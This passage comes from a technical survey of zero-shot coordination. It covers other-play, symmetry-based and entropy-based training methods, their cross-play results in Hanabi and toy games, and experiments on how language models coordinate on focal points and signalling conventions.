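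The designers are also in equilibrium when they all use the method. Suppose one of them could gain by switching to another algorithm. Then let every designer in an equivalent position make that switch with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the expected gain from a single switch outweighs any expected loss from several. The designers would then do better while still treating equivalent positions alike, so the original method would not have been optimal.

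### Testing the method

Treutlein and colleagues tested tie-breaking on the two-stage game and on the asymmetric lever game, which has two agents, three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the agents earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and otherwise lose 1. In the third round, the team earns 1 if the first agent pulls lever 3, whatever the second agent pulls. As before, each agent sees the other's previous pull.

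The third round is easy, but it gives the two agents different roles, so a policy can treat them differently after a mismatch in the first round. If one agent switches and the other repeats, they always match in the second round. They earn 0 on average in the first round and 1 in each of the others, or 2 in total. Four policies reach this score, because either agent can be the one that switches after a mismatch, and after a match both can repeat or both can switch. Two agents earn 1 on average if their policies disagree on one of these choices, and 0 if they disagree on both.

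For each game, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies and divided them into ten groups of 32, each representing one designer's candidates. They repeated the selection with 20 different random networks. The table gives the average cross-play reward between groups, by the number of candidates each designer could choose from. With one candidate, the method is plain other-play.

| Candidates per designer | Two-stage game | Asymmetric game |
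|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the two-stage game, 163 training runs produced one rule and 157 the other, so plain other-play earned about 0, as the formula predicts. Extra candidates help because a designer can choose the preferred rule only if at least one run has found it. If each run is equally likely to find either rule, all $K$ miss the preferred one with probability $1/2^K$, and two designers should earn

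$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{1-K}\right)^2.$$

That is 0.125 for two candidates, 0.38 for four and 0.49 for eight. The measured value for four candidates is higher, but it comes from only ten groups.

In the asymmetric game, 140 of the 320 runs learned the most common policy, in which the second agent switches after a mismatch and both agents repeat after a match. The other three policies were learned in 67, 62 and 51 runs. Treutlein and colleagues note that designers could break the tie by choosing the policy that training finds most often. The designers would not need a shared random network, but their training programs would have to favor the same policy.

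These are toy problems, and training for both games took about three days on a 2017 laptop. The experiments confirm that the tie arises in practice and that the repair works when the tied policies fall into two or four clear groups. A game like Hanabi might have far more groups, and each designer would then need many more training runs to be likely to find the preferred one.

### The agreement behind the solution

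The method works only if the designers use the same random network, and Treutlein and colleagues object to their own solution for this reason. They think zero-shot coordination was supposed to prevent arbitrary tie-breaking. Agreeing on a random seed in advance is similar to agreeing in advance to switch after a match.

Treutlein and colleagues consider "repeat" the reasonable policy in the two-stage game, but only 4 of the 20 random networks ranked it first. At that rate, two designers who each drew their own network would choose the same policy 68% of the time and earn 0.18 on average. If they shared a network, they would earn 0.5.

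The label-free coordination problem permits such agreements because it hides only the labels. The designers may agree on everything else about the algorithm, including its constants and code. They could even agree on the fifth-card code in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues think tie-breaking can be legitimate. A central authority could recommend one tie-breaking rule for many tasks, which would help designers who cannot train their agents together or share labels. Designers might also share a natural bias, such as a preference for simple policies, that favours "repeat" without any agreement.

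The asymmetric game raises a different problem, because none of its four optimal policies seems right to Treutlein and colleagues. After a mismatch, each policy makes one particular agent switch. The agents differ only in their third-round tasks, which have nothing to do with who should switch in the second round. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random after a mismatch, as they do in the two-stage game. Such a policy earns 1.5 instead of 2, so other-play does not learn it and tie-breaking cannot select it. No optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem can learn it either.

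Average reward alone gives little reason to prefer the random policy, however. Suppose that two designers independently choose which agent should switch, and that each chooses the second agent with probability $r$. After a mismatch, their agents earn

$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 - 2r(1-r) = (2r-1)^2$$

on average in the next round. This is 0 if the designers choose with a fair coin and positive if they lean the same way, whereas the random policy always earns 0. Assigning the roles arbitrarily is therefore never worse on average, although some pairs of agents will fail after every mismatch and others after none. The case for randomising has to rest on the idea that agents should not act on a distinction without a good reason.

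### Sharing ideas but not code

Treutlein and colleagues propose a revised setting in which the designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes a program independently and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. The designers can no longer use a shared random network, but they can still agree on a principle such as "repeat what worked".

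They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and that the new setting has no straightforward formal definition. In their own experiments, they gave the agents a bonus for randomness during training, partly so that in every run the agents would choose evenly between options that don't affect the score. This left fewer distinct policies to break ties among. The bonus is a borderline case because randomising between such options sounds like an idea, but the size of the bonus, which they set to 0.5 after trying four values, is a parameter.

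Requiring that the designers can state the idea briefly does not help either. "Switch after a match" is as short as "repeat after a match", and both rules work without labels. To exclude "switch after a match", the designers need a shared sense of which rule is more natural, much as people need a shared sense of relevance to follow a precedent.

The Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues comes closest to this setting because it kept the idea fixed and varied the details of the code. But a single research group wrote every version, so the test could not show whether independent teams would interpret the same idea the same way.

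### Harsanyi and Selten's stricter symmetry

Game theorists had already studied how to choose among equally good ways to play. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that picks one equilibrium in any game, including games whose players want different things. They required the rule to be invariant to isomorphisms, so that renaming the players or their options could not change the choice. This requirement is close to the one behind label-free coordination, but it can have a very different effect in games with several rounds.

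Harsanyi and Selten's theory uses a form of game that splits each player into separate decision-makers, one for every situation the player might face. A symmetry can renumber each decision-maker's options separately, as long as the payoffs stay the same. Treutlein and colleagues apply this to the two-stage game with ten levers. The rewards in the second round don't depend on the first round, so renumbering the levers in the second round alone is a symmetry. It is as if someone shuffled the levers between rounds, so that the agents could no longer tell which one they had just pulled.

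An invariant strategy must therefore choose at random among all ten levers in both rounds. The agents match one time in ten, which gives an average of −0.8 per round and −1.6 in total. Under other-play, the agents also start at random but repeat any match, and after a mismatch they choose at random between the two levers already pulled. They earn an average of 0.1 in the second round and −0.7 in total. Treutlein and colleagues regard this policy as a good solution to zero-shot coordination, but Harsanyi and Selten's requirement rules it out. Under that requirement, agents also could never learn during a game what each other's messages mean.

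This comparison is informal. Treutlein and colleagues had to translate the Dec-POMDP into Harsanyi and Selten's framework themselves, and they leave open whether there is a better way to apply the theory. Computing the full solution would also be infeasible for large games.

In the game with two levers, the stricter symmetry removes the tie. Swapping the levers in the second round alone turns "repeat" into "switch", so an invariant strategy cannot favour either. But the agents then have to choose at random in both rounds and earn 0, the same as under other-play with an unresolved tie. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether there is a "Goldilocks" concept of symmetry, strict enough to make tie-breaking unnecessary but loose enough to let agents coordinate as much as possible, though they do not offer one.

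## Which differences count as arbitrary

A lever's identity from one round to the next counts as a label in Harsanyi and Selten's theory but as structure in the label-free coordination problem. Both definitions are consistent, but they lead to different play, so the instruction to "ignore the labels" is incomplete until someone decides which differences are labels. A designer can list those differences, have a program learn them, or look for a training method that doesn't require the list.

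### Building known symmetries into a network

Other-play shows an agent relabelled games and relies on training to make it treat them alike. In 2022, Muglich and colleagues changed the network itself so that it could not treat them differently. The designer first chooses a group $G$ of relabellings, which is a set that contains the reverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. The modified network relabels the agent's history in every way that $G$ allows, runs the original network on each version, translates the outputs back and averages them:

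$$S(\psi)(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\psi\big(g(a) \mid g(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\psi(a \mid \tau)$ is the original network's output for action $a$ after history $\tau$. Relabeling the game before the network sees it only reorders the terms of the sum, so the result is equivariant whatever the original network does. A network that is already equivariant is unchanged, because all its terms are equal.

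Hanabi has 120 colour permutations, and other tasks can have far more, so Muglich and colleagues used only some of them. If the five colours are arranged in a ring, one of their groups contains the ring's five rotations, and the other adds its five reflections. The choice of group affects which conventions remain possible. For example, naming the next colour clockwise from the previous hint could mean "discard". This code still works after a rotation but not after a reflection, which reverses the direction. A code based on whether two colours are neighbours works with both groups, and only the full set of permutations would rule it out.

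The averaging can also improve agents that other researchers have already trained. The table gives average Hanabi scores when agents from separate runs play together. Independent Q-learning is a basic method in which each agent learns the values of its own actions.

| Original training | Unchanged | Averaged over 5 relabellings | Averaged over 10 relabellings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
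| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The other-play agents had trained with all 120 permutations, so their improvement suggests that training had not made them fully equivariant. The first row is less encouraging. If a network responds very differently to each colour, the average of its responses is close to random play. Like other-play, averaging leaves the fifth-card code intact.

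Muglich and colleagues also trained new agents with relabellings from the smaller groups and then averaged their outputs. These agents scored 15.45 with five relabellings and 16.08 with ten. The second score is only about one standard error above other-play's 15.32, although the agents lost all their lives less often, in 19.7% of games compared with 30.8%.

### Learning which policies are interchangeable

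*Expected Return Symmetries* identifies symmetries by their effect on performance instead of relying on a list from the designer. A transformation of actions and observations counts as a symmetry if it turns the best self-play policies into other policies that are just as good, even if it changes the task's dynamics or rewards.

The definition uses policies that choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, as in off-belief learning. If $\Pi_*$ is the set of such policies with the highest self-play return, the expected return symmetries are

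$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi_*\}.$$

The randomness in these policies matters because a policy that always takes its best action never reaches most situations, so a transformation could scramble its behaviour in those situations without lowering its score.

Every ordinary symmetry is also an expected return symmetry. It leaves the return of every policy unchanged and carries the value of each action over to the relabelled action, so it turns any optimal policy into an optimal policy. Some expected return symmetries are not ordinary symmetries, though. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, they get 1 point immediately, and if both choose the second, they get 1 point a step later. Swapping the actions changes when the point arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry. But if later rewards are not discounted,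 both ways of matching give a total of 1 point, and the swap is an expected return symmetry.

To find such transformations, each agent first trains several self-play policies and freezes them. In Hanabi, it then picks two moves to swap and trains a second network to alter the observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the swap. It does this for 64 random pairs of moves and keeps the 11 transformations that best preserve the score. Extra terms in the training objective favour transformations that work in combination and undo themselves when applied twice. Finally, the agent trains with other-play, using the learned transformations instead of the designer's list.

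*Expected Return Symmetries* tests this in two-player Hanabi with independent PPO, a standard method that adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven learned transformations helped much more than all 120 real ones. Other-play's score of 8.61 is weak, since it reached 22.07 in 2020 with a different learning method and an auxiliary task. But the two versions here use the same learning method, so comparing them is still informative.

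### What a larger set of symmetries removes

Other-play becomes self-play if the designer treats no two policies as interchangeable, and it prepares the agent for a partner that plays at random if the designer treats all of them as interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* looks for a set between these extremes that includes the different policies sensible partners might use but leaves out the poor ones. Such a set is still not enough, because designers could choose transformations that leave one favourite policy unchanged. They would then all train that policy, but only because they had agreed on it in advance.

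The game with the delayed point illustrates the cost of a larger set. Two people might both take the earlier point, for no better reason than that there is nothing to gain by waiting, and earn 1. An agent that treats the two actions as interchangeable can't use that difference. If both members of a team choose the first action with probability $p$, their average return with an unswapped and a swapped partner is

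$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. Ordinary other-play doesn't choose between the actions either, because it rates both agreements equally, but the timing remains available for breaking the tie. A small change in the description would settle the matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later point is worth only 0.99, so the swap no longer preserves the best policies.

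Something similar could happen in Hanabi. The rules distinguish colours from ranks, but a team can play well by using either kind of hint to mean "play this card". If a learned transformation swaps these two conventions with little loss of score, training will discourage the agent from relying on either. People on Hanab.live treat a colour hint as a reason to play, so this would remove a convention that a human partner might have understood. *Expected Return Symmetries* pairs its agents only with others trained by the same method, so its results cannot show whether such a convention was lost.

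A second experiment used a cooperative cooking game from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Learned symmetries raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at playing with their own partners. Perhaps the learned transformations were inaccurate, so the agents had to prepare for partners whose behaviour made little sense.

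### Randomness in place of a list

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, do without explicit symmetries. They add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau)\log \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

The entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Many training methods include a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Forkel and colleagues make this bonus much larger, and after training they have the agent play greedily, always taking its most probable action.

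Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is extremely large, rewards hardly matter and training leads to uniformly random play from any starting point. As $\alpha$ decreases, rewards begin to favour some actions, but Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold above which only one policy balances the rewards against the bonus. Relabelling by a symmetry of the task changes neither the rewards nor the entropy, so this policy must be equivariant, for the same reason as the unique policy in off-belief learning.

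At the balance point, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's value if everyone keeps playing this noisy policy. The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest $Q$, and always choosing it can recover much of the score lost to randomness.

The entropy bonus must apply only to the current choice. If agents were also rewarded for future entropy, they would have a reason to seek out situations with many equally good options. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which this incentive makes agents more likely to settle on one of two symmetric conventions.

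Their theorem assumes exact, continuous updates and a separate set of probabilities for every possible history. An earlier version also covered noisy updates in discrete steps, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof. They still expect the claim to be true. Neither version covers neural networks, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

### Current cross-play scores in Hanabi

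Forkel and colleagues trained independent PPO agents with $\alpha = 0.01$ and with a higher $\alpha$, which was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. The table gives the average scores for greedy play.

| Players | Low α, self-play | Low α, cross-play | High α, self-play | High α, cross-play |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
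| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A network that processes public and private information separately did even better in cross-play, scoring from 24.46 with two players to 23.59 with five. In the same study, off-belief learning scored only slightly lower in the two-player game, at 24.30, but one run took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for independent PPO.

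These averages come from four or five runs each, and they depend on other settings, such as how much training relies on the agent's own estimate of future reward rather than the rewards it actually receives. When Forkel and colleagues gave the estimate more weight by lowering this setting from 0.9 to 0.8, cross-play at $\alpha = 0.05$ fell from 24.48 to 16.18. They suspect that errors in the estimate can favour one of two symmetric options. Designers may therefore have to agree on more than using plenty of entropy, though they don't seem to need identical values of $\alpha$. Agents trained with different values cooperated almost perfectly when both values were high and close together.

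### When high entropy hides the better option

A policy that suits a noisy partner may be wrong for a reliable one. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 by matching on either of the first two, 2 by matching on the third and nothing otherwise. The best equivariant policy is to choose the third, which earns 2. But against a nearly random partner, each of the first two actions earns about 1 and the third about 0.67. A greedy player therefore splits evenly between the first two, and two such players average 1.5 together.

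The ten-lever game has the same problem. Above the entropy threshold, the agents prefer the nine 1-point levers and match one time in nine, as they do with off-belief learning.

Forkel and colleagues also use a version of the Cat and Dog game in which removing the barrier costs 3 and either player can stop for 1. With $\alpha = 8.3$, a Bob who sees the animal guesses correctly with probability 0.70, guesses wrongly with probability 0.06 and stops with probability 0.24. His turn is worth about

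$$0.70 \times 10 - 0.06 \times 10 + 0.24 \times 1 \approx 6.6.$$

Removing the barrier is therefore worth about 3.6 to Alice, more than the 1 she gets by stopping, so she removes it. Once both play greedily, they earn 7.

If removing the barrier costs 8, the best equivariant policy still removes it, for a total of 2. But at $\alpha = 8.3$ removing it looks like a loss of about 1.4, so Alice stops. No value of $\alpha$ produces the right policy, because Bob is reliable enough for Alice to remove the barrier only when $\alpha$ is below about 4, and with that little entropy the agents give the light an arbitrary meaning instead.

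Yokai appears to have this problem too. Its self-play and cross-play scores were equal only when the entropy was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. Hanabi may suit the method because many of its hints are useful even to a fairly random partner.

### What the agent can see

Gessler and colleagues warn that low cross-play scores can have causes other than incompatible conventions. In their Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, and whether the number is odd or even reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses. But a Bob trained in self-play learns only the bulbs that his partner used, so he fails with a stranger who prefers another button. When they trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he succeeded with everyone.

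Gessler and colleagues found much the same in the original Overcooked, an older version of the cooking game. They collected situations from games between separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further self-play, without training two different policies together. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. Much of the original gap between self-play and cross-play scores came from unfamiliar situations, so they designed a version that also tests communication.

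In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, only one cook knows the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. The obvious symmetry is swapping the two ingredients a recipe can call for. Gessler and colleagues trained agents with other-play on this swap, and the agents' average cross-play score was 47. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) used the same swap in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* and got 116.8.

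The agents in the two studies saw the kitchen differently. In the original encoding, each cook's limited view sits at its true position on a map of the whole kitchen, with zeros everywhere else, so an agent can tell where it is. Benintendi and colleagues instead cropped the view and centred it on the agent. They attribute the higher score to this change, reporting that with the original encoding their agents developed additional conventions tied to fixed positions. Swapping the ingredients would not disrupt a convention such as always waiting at the same counter.

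Benintendi and colleagues report the 47 only as a reference, because the agents that produced it received different observations. A Dec-POMDP includes its observation function, so the two encodings are formally different tasks. Their agents also worked from images, which the researchers had to add to the game. Other-play accounts for at most part of the 116.8, since ordinary self-play with the centred views already scored 104.2 in cross-play. The 12.6 difference could easily be due to chance, as the standard errors are 10.9 for other-play and 17.8 for self-play, which gives about 21 for the difference.

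A fixed position is not strictly a label, because counters differ in how far they are from the pot, so exchanging two of them usually changes the task. The centred view hides absolute position to discourage conventions based on it, even though no list of symmetries would include absolute position. Hiding it could make coordination harder in a kitchen where "the counter by the door" would be an obvious meeting place.

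### The designer's description

The definition of a symmetry determines which differences in a complete Dec-POMDP are labels, but the designer has to choose how to describe the task as a Dec-POMDP and which symmetries to use in training.

Suppose ten equal levers stand in a row and one, chosen at random, is red. The reward depends only on whether the players match, so exchanging any two levers while leaving the colours where they are is a symmetry. Training with all such exchanges makes the red lever useless as a signal. But a designer who thinks of colour as part of the lever might list only the rearrangements that move each colour along with its lever. "Pull the red one" still works under all of those, so other-play would let agents coordinate on the red lever.

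Small differences in measurement can matter just as much. Suppose one of the nine 1-point levers in the original game is worth 1.001 points. If a designer records this value, other-play chooses that lever because it is both unique and best. Another designer rounds to two decimal places, which makes the nine levers identical, so other-play chooses the 0.9 lever. Both designers have applied the method correctly to their own descriptions, but their agents will never match.

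## Language models that read the labels

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It usually receives a task as a written description, so it processes the labels as words. It has learned how people use "red", "first" or "heads", and other models have learned this from much the same text. This shared background, which label-free methods do not use, may lead two models from different companies to favour the same option.

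*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin to show what labels add. For two players who ignore the words "heads" and "tails", trying to call the same side is the same problem as trying to call opposite sides. Their only strategy that treats both players alike is to choose at random, which succeeds half the time in either game.

### Similar habits and deliberate matching

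Two models can give the same answer because they are trying to match or because they would have given that answer anyway. To separate these causes, Ballestero and colleagues extended the experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden. They asked 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as "name a city", and put the same questions 50 times each to 16 language models. Some participants could give any valid answer, others had to match a partner's answer, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner. The table gives the probability that two answers were the same.

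| Pair | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models matched far more often than people, but they already had most of this lead when they chose freely. Trying to match raised the match rate by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies of the same model and 16 for different models. This comparison slightly understates the effect on models, which had less room to improve. Trying to match removed a third of the disagreement between copies, a quarter between different models and a fifth between people.

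Some of the matching was clearly deliberate. Asked for a positive number, models gave the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when choosing freely and 78.8% when they had to match. People in the earlier experiment also switched to 1. But three of the 16 models agreed with their own copies less often when they tried to match than when they chose freely. Another, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with its copies about 92% of the time whether or not it was trying to match.

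The same similarity is a handicap when two agents have to do different things. The models' written reasoning in this case mostly recommended obscure answers, which doesn't help if the other copy picks the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, agreement between copies fell from 27% to 12%. The models could evidently have done better, but they did not use this method unprompted.

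### Matching people's focal points

Models that often agree with each other may not agree with people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on the 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. Their main comparison pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

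When they chose freely, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When they tried to match, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family did better. On the normalised index, where 1 is chance, people scored 2.18 in Nottingham, Llama models 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14. (The paper also states that people still outperformed single families there, which does not fit the Llama average.)

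Individual questions show where the models went wrong. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people who were trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the order varied. Given 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. That rule does single out one year, but few people would think of it.

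Aharon and colleagues improved the first result by advising the models to choose an option entirely different from the others. The models then nearly always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province, and scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But the index measures agreement within a group, so a model that chooses Ontario would still fail to coordinate with a person who chooses Florida.

When Aharon and colleagues drew answers from a combined pool of people and GPT-oss-120B, the index was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Telling the model that it came from the same city as its human partner and should choose accordingly reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. The same instruction raised agreement among the models to the human level or above. However, it gave every model the same rule for reading the options, so it worked partly as an agreement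 made in advance. It also changed the task, because the original instructions had described the partner as another language model.

More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. With the local instruction, it often chose 1978 in the question about years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

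The models did better when a spatial cue was available. In a bargaining game, two players each assign the discs on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree about a disc, its new owner earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with those students had made in an earlier study. The two sides earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two students, but a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player earned 66 or 76 with the students, depending on which side it played.

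They also asked models to predict where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. Prompts about human movement and landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres at best. For the 36 hikers whose location another model had classified as conspicuous, the error fell by 170 metres, from 2,580. This tests whether a model can predict where people end up, but not whether it can coordinate, since a lost hiker may not be trying to match anyone's guess.

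### Two natural meanings for one light

Hayler and colleagues tested language models in small games where a wrong assumption about the partner loses points. They told each model that its partner might come from elsewhere and that it should aim for a high score in such pairings. In one game, Cat and Dog, Alice can either use a light to signal the animal to Bob without losing points, or remove the barrier for a safe total of 5 points.

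In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini's reasoning included the point that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, but it chose "on" to mean cat, on the grounds that acting usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning and "on" for dog as the natural convention, so it guessed wrong. Its reasoning did not mention the option of stopping for a small reward.

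Many models did not have a usable code. Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same situation 100 times and recorded its choices. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from it. These models may have considered only the animal in front of them, deciding that "on" means cat when they saw a cat and dog when they saw a dog.

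Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. As Alice they removed the barrier, and as Bob they stopped if they saw only the light. They played worse when the researchers turned off their reasoning, so a preference for the safe action does not fully explain their success.

If models had a stable idea of the natural code, they should be able to use it with their own copies and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. The two smaller models also removed the barrier less often, with the rate falling from over 95% to about 50% when they saw a dog. Learning that their partner was a copy gave the models a reason to rely on a convention, but it didn't give them a convention that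 worked.

Ballestero and colleagues found no significant effect when they told models about a copy. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the models were trying to match, with a standard error of 1.4. To name the same city, two copies only need the same favourite answer, but in Cat and Dog, Alice needs a rule that gives a different signal for each animal, and Bob has to apply that rule in reverse.

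Hayler and colleagues also changed the wording while keeping the rewards the same. When they replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to stop the game as Alice. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini sent uninformative signals in every version. The researchers did not pair a model that read German with one that read English.

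Newer models still have trouble with the game. The table shows how often three of them, playing Alice, removed the barrier at each level of reasoning the researchers allowed. In nearly all the other cases they used the light.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because GPT-5 mini more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option much less often than the older GPT-5.2. In a further test, four models played all 16 combinations of roles and scored about 3.3 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, whereas its predecessor had relied on the light. The models played only five games per combination, so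 the other scores are very uncertain.

### Alphabetical order as a convention

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the games. Each model wrote the rules for both roles together. The researchers then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob, much as cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. In Cat and Dog, the average score was 9.75 when both roles came from the same program but −0.51 when they came from programs by different models.

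Many programs tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by matching the options in order. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, so a program can match "cat" with the first signal. But the programs ordered the signals differently. Some put "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically, and others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Translation can also reverse the order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

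In another game, alphabetical order worked very well. In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds card 1 or card 2 and sees only their own card. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a version modified by Hayler and colleagues, the team gets a safe 8 points if the first player chooses B. The first player can instead use A or C to signal their card, and the team earns 10 if the second player reads the signal correctly. A could mean card 1 and C card 2, or the reverse, and the rewards don't favour either code, so a label-free method takes the safe 8.

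Programs by different models averaged 9.53. Most used A for card 1 and C for card 2, or at least read the signals that way. Their designers had not agreed on this, but the order of the two lists was enough for the programs to coordinate. Models that chose their moves directly, without writing a program, scored lower. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.80 and 7.88 when paired with copies of themselves, slightly below the safe 8.

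In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same habit lowers scores. The rewards favour a single code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, which reverses alphabetical order. This code earns 10 every time, and a player could find it from the game's structure alone. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that used it, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one that used A for card 1 and B for card 2, and called that code natural. Across different models, the average score was 6.48, although always choosing B would have earned 8.

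Labels can also be ordered in more than one way. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether a blue or red lever is correct. The game's description lists blue before red and square before circle. One of Grok 4.1 Fast's programs matched the two lists in that order, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used a square for "same lever as last time" and a circle for "the other one". All three codes are sensible, but they are incompatible with one another. Programs by different models averaged about 25 points in this game, half of what they would have earned by revealing the correct lever every time.

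### A red arrow against a better payoff

Hayler and colleagues designed the Semantic Selection game so that labels and rewards conflict. One lever gives the highest reward, 1.01, while another has a big red arrow pointing to it. Two players do well if they both choose the same one of these levers. Matching matters much more than the extra hundredth of a point, so a player should mostly care about which of the two the partner will choose.

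Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the highest reward, both here and in a similar signalling game. The others switched between the two, so models often failed to match. Each model could easily see what the arrow suggested and which lever had the highest reward, but they did not share a rule for deciding between these cues. Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students had a similar problem when they had to choose between a famous president and the option that was different.

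An agent trained with other-play would ignore the arrow and choose 1.01. This helps only if its partner does the same, and the agent would have earned nothing if paired with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that independent developers add to their models' instructions. Their hand-written version instructs a model to avoid actions that assume an arbitrary convention. The model should check whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace the one it plans to use, and whether symmetric players could swap the roles it assigns them.

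The question about roles applies to a game in which two players meet at a narrow tunnel. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player moving right gives way, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player has priority. Either rule would work if both players followed it.

This approach is close to the setting Treutlein and colleagues proposed, in which designers share ideas but not code. But the developers would have to agree on the exact wording, or at least on texts that have the same effect.

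With the hand-written definition, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each earned 5 in every Cat and Dog game with their own copies. Without it, they averaged −0.75 and 4.50. The four models in the later test also earned 5 in every combination of roles. Examples of good play from three other games helped less, if at all, giving an average of about 4.3.

The results for programs were more mixed. The table gives the average scores when different models wrote the programs.

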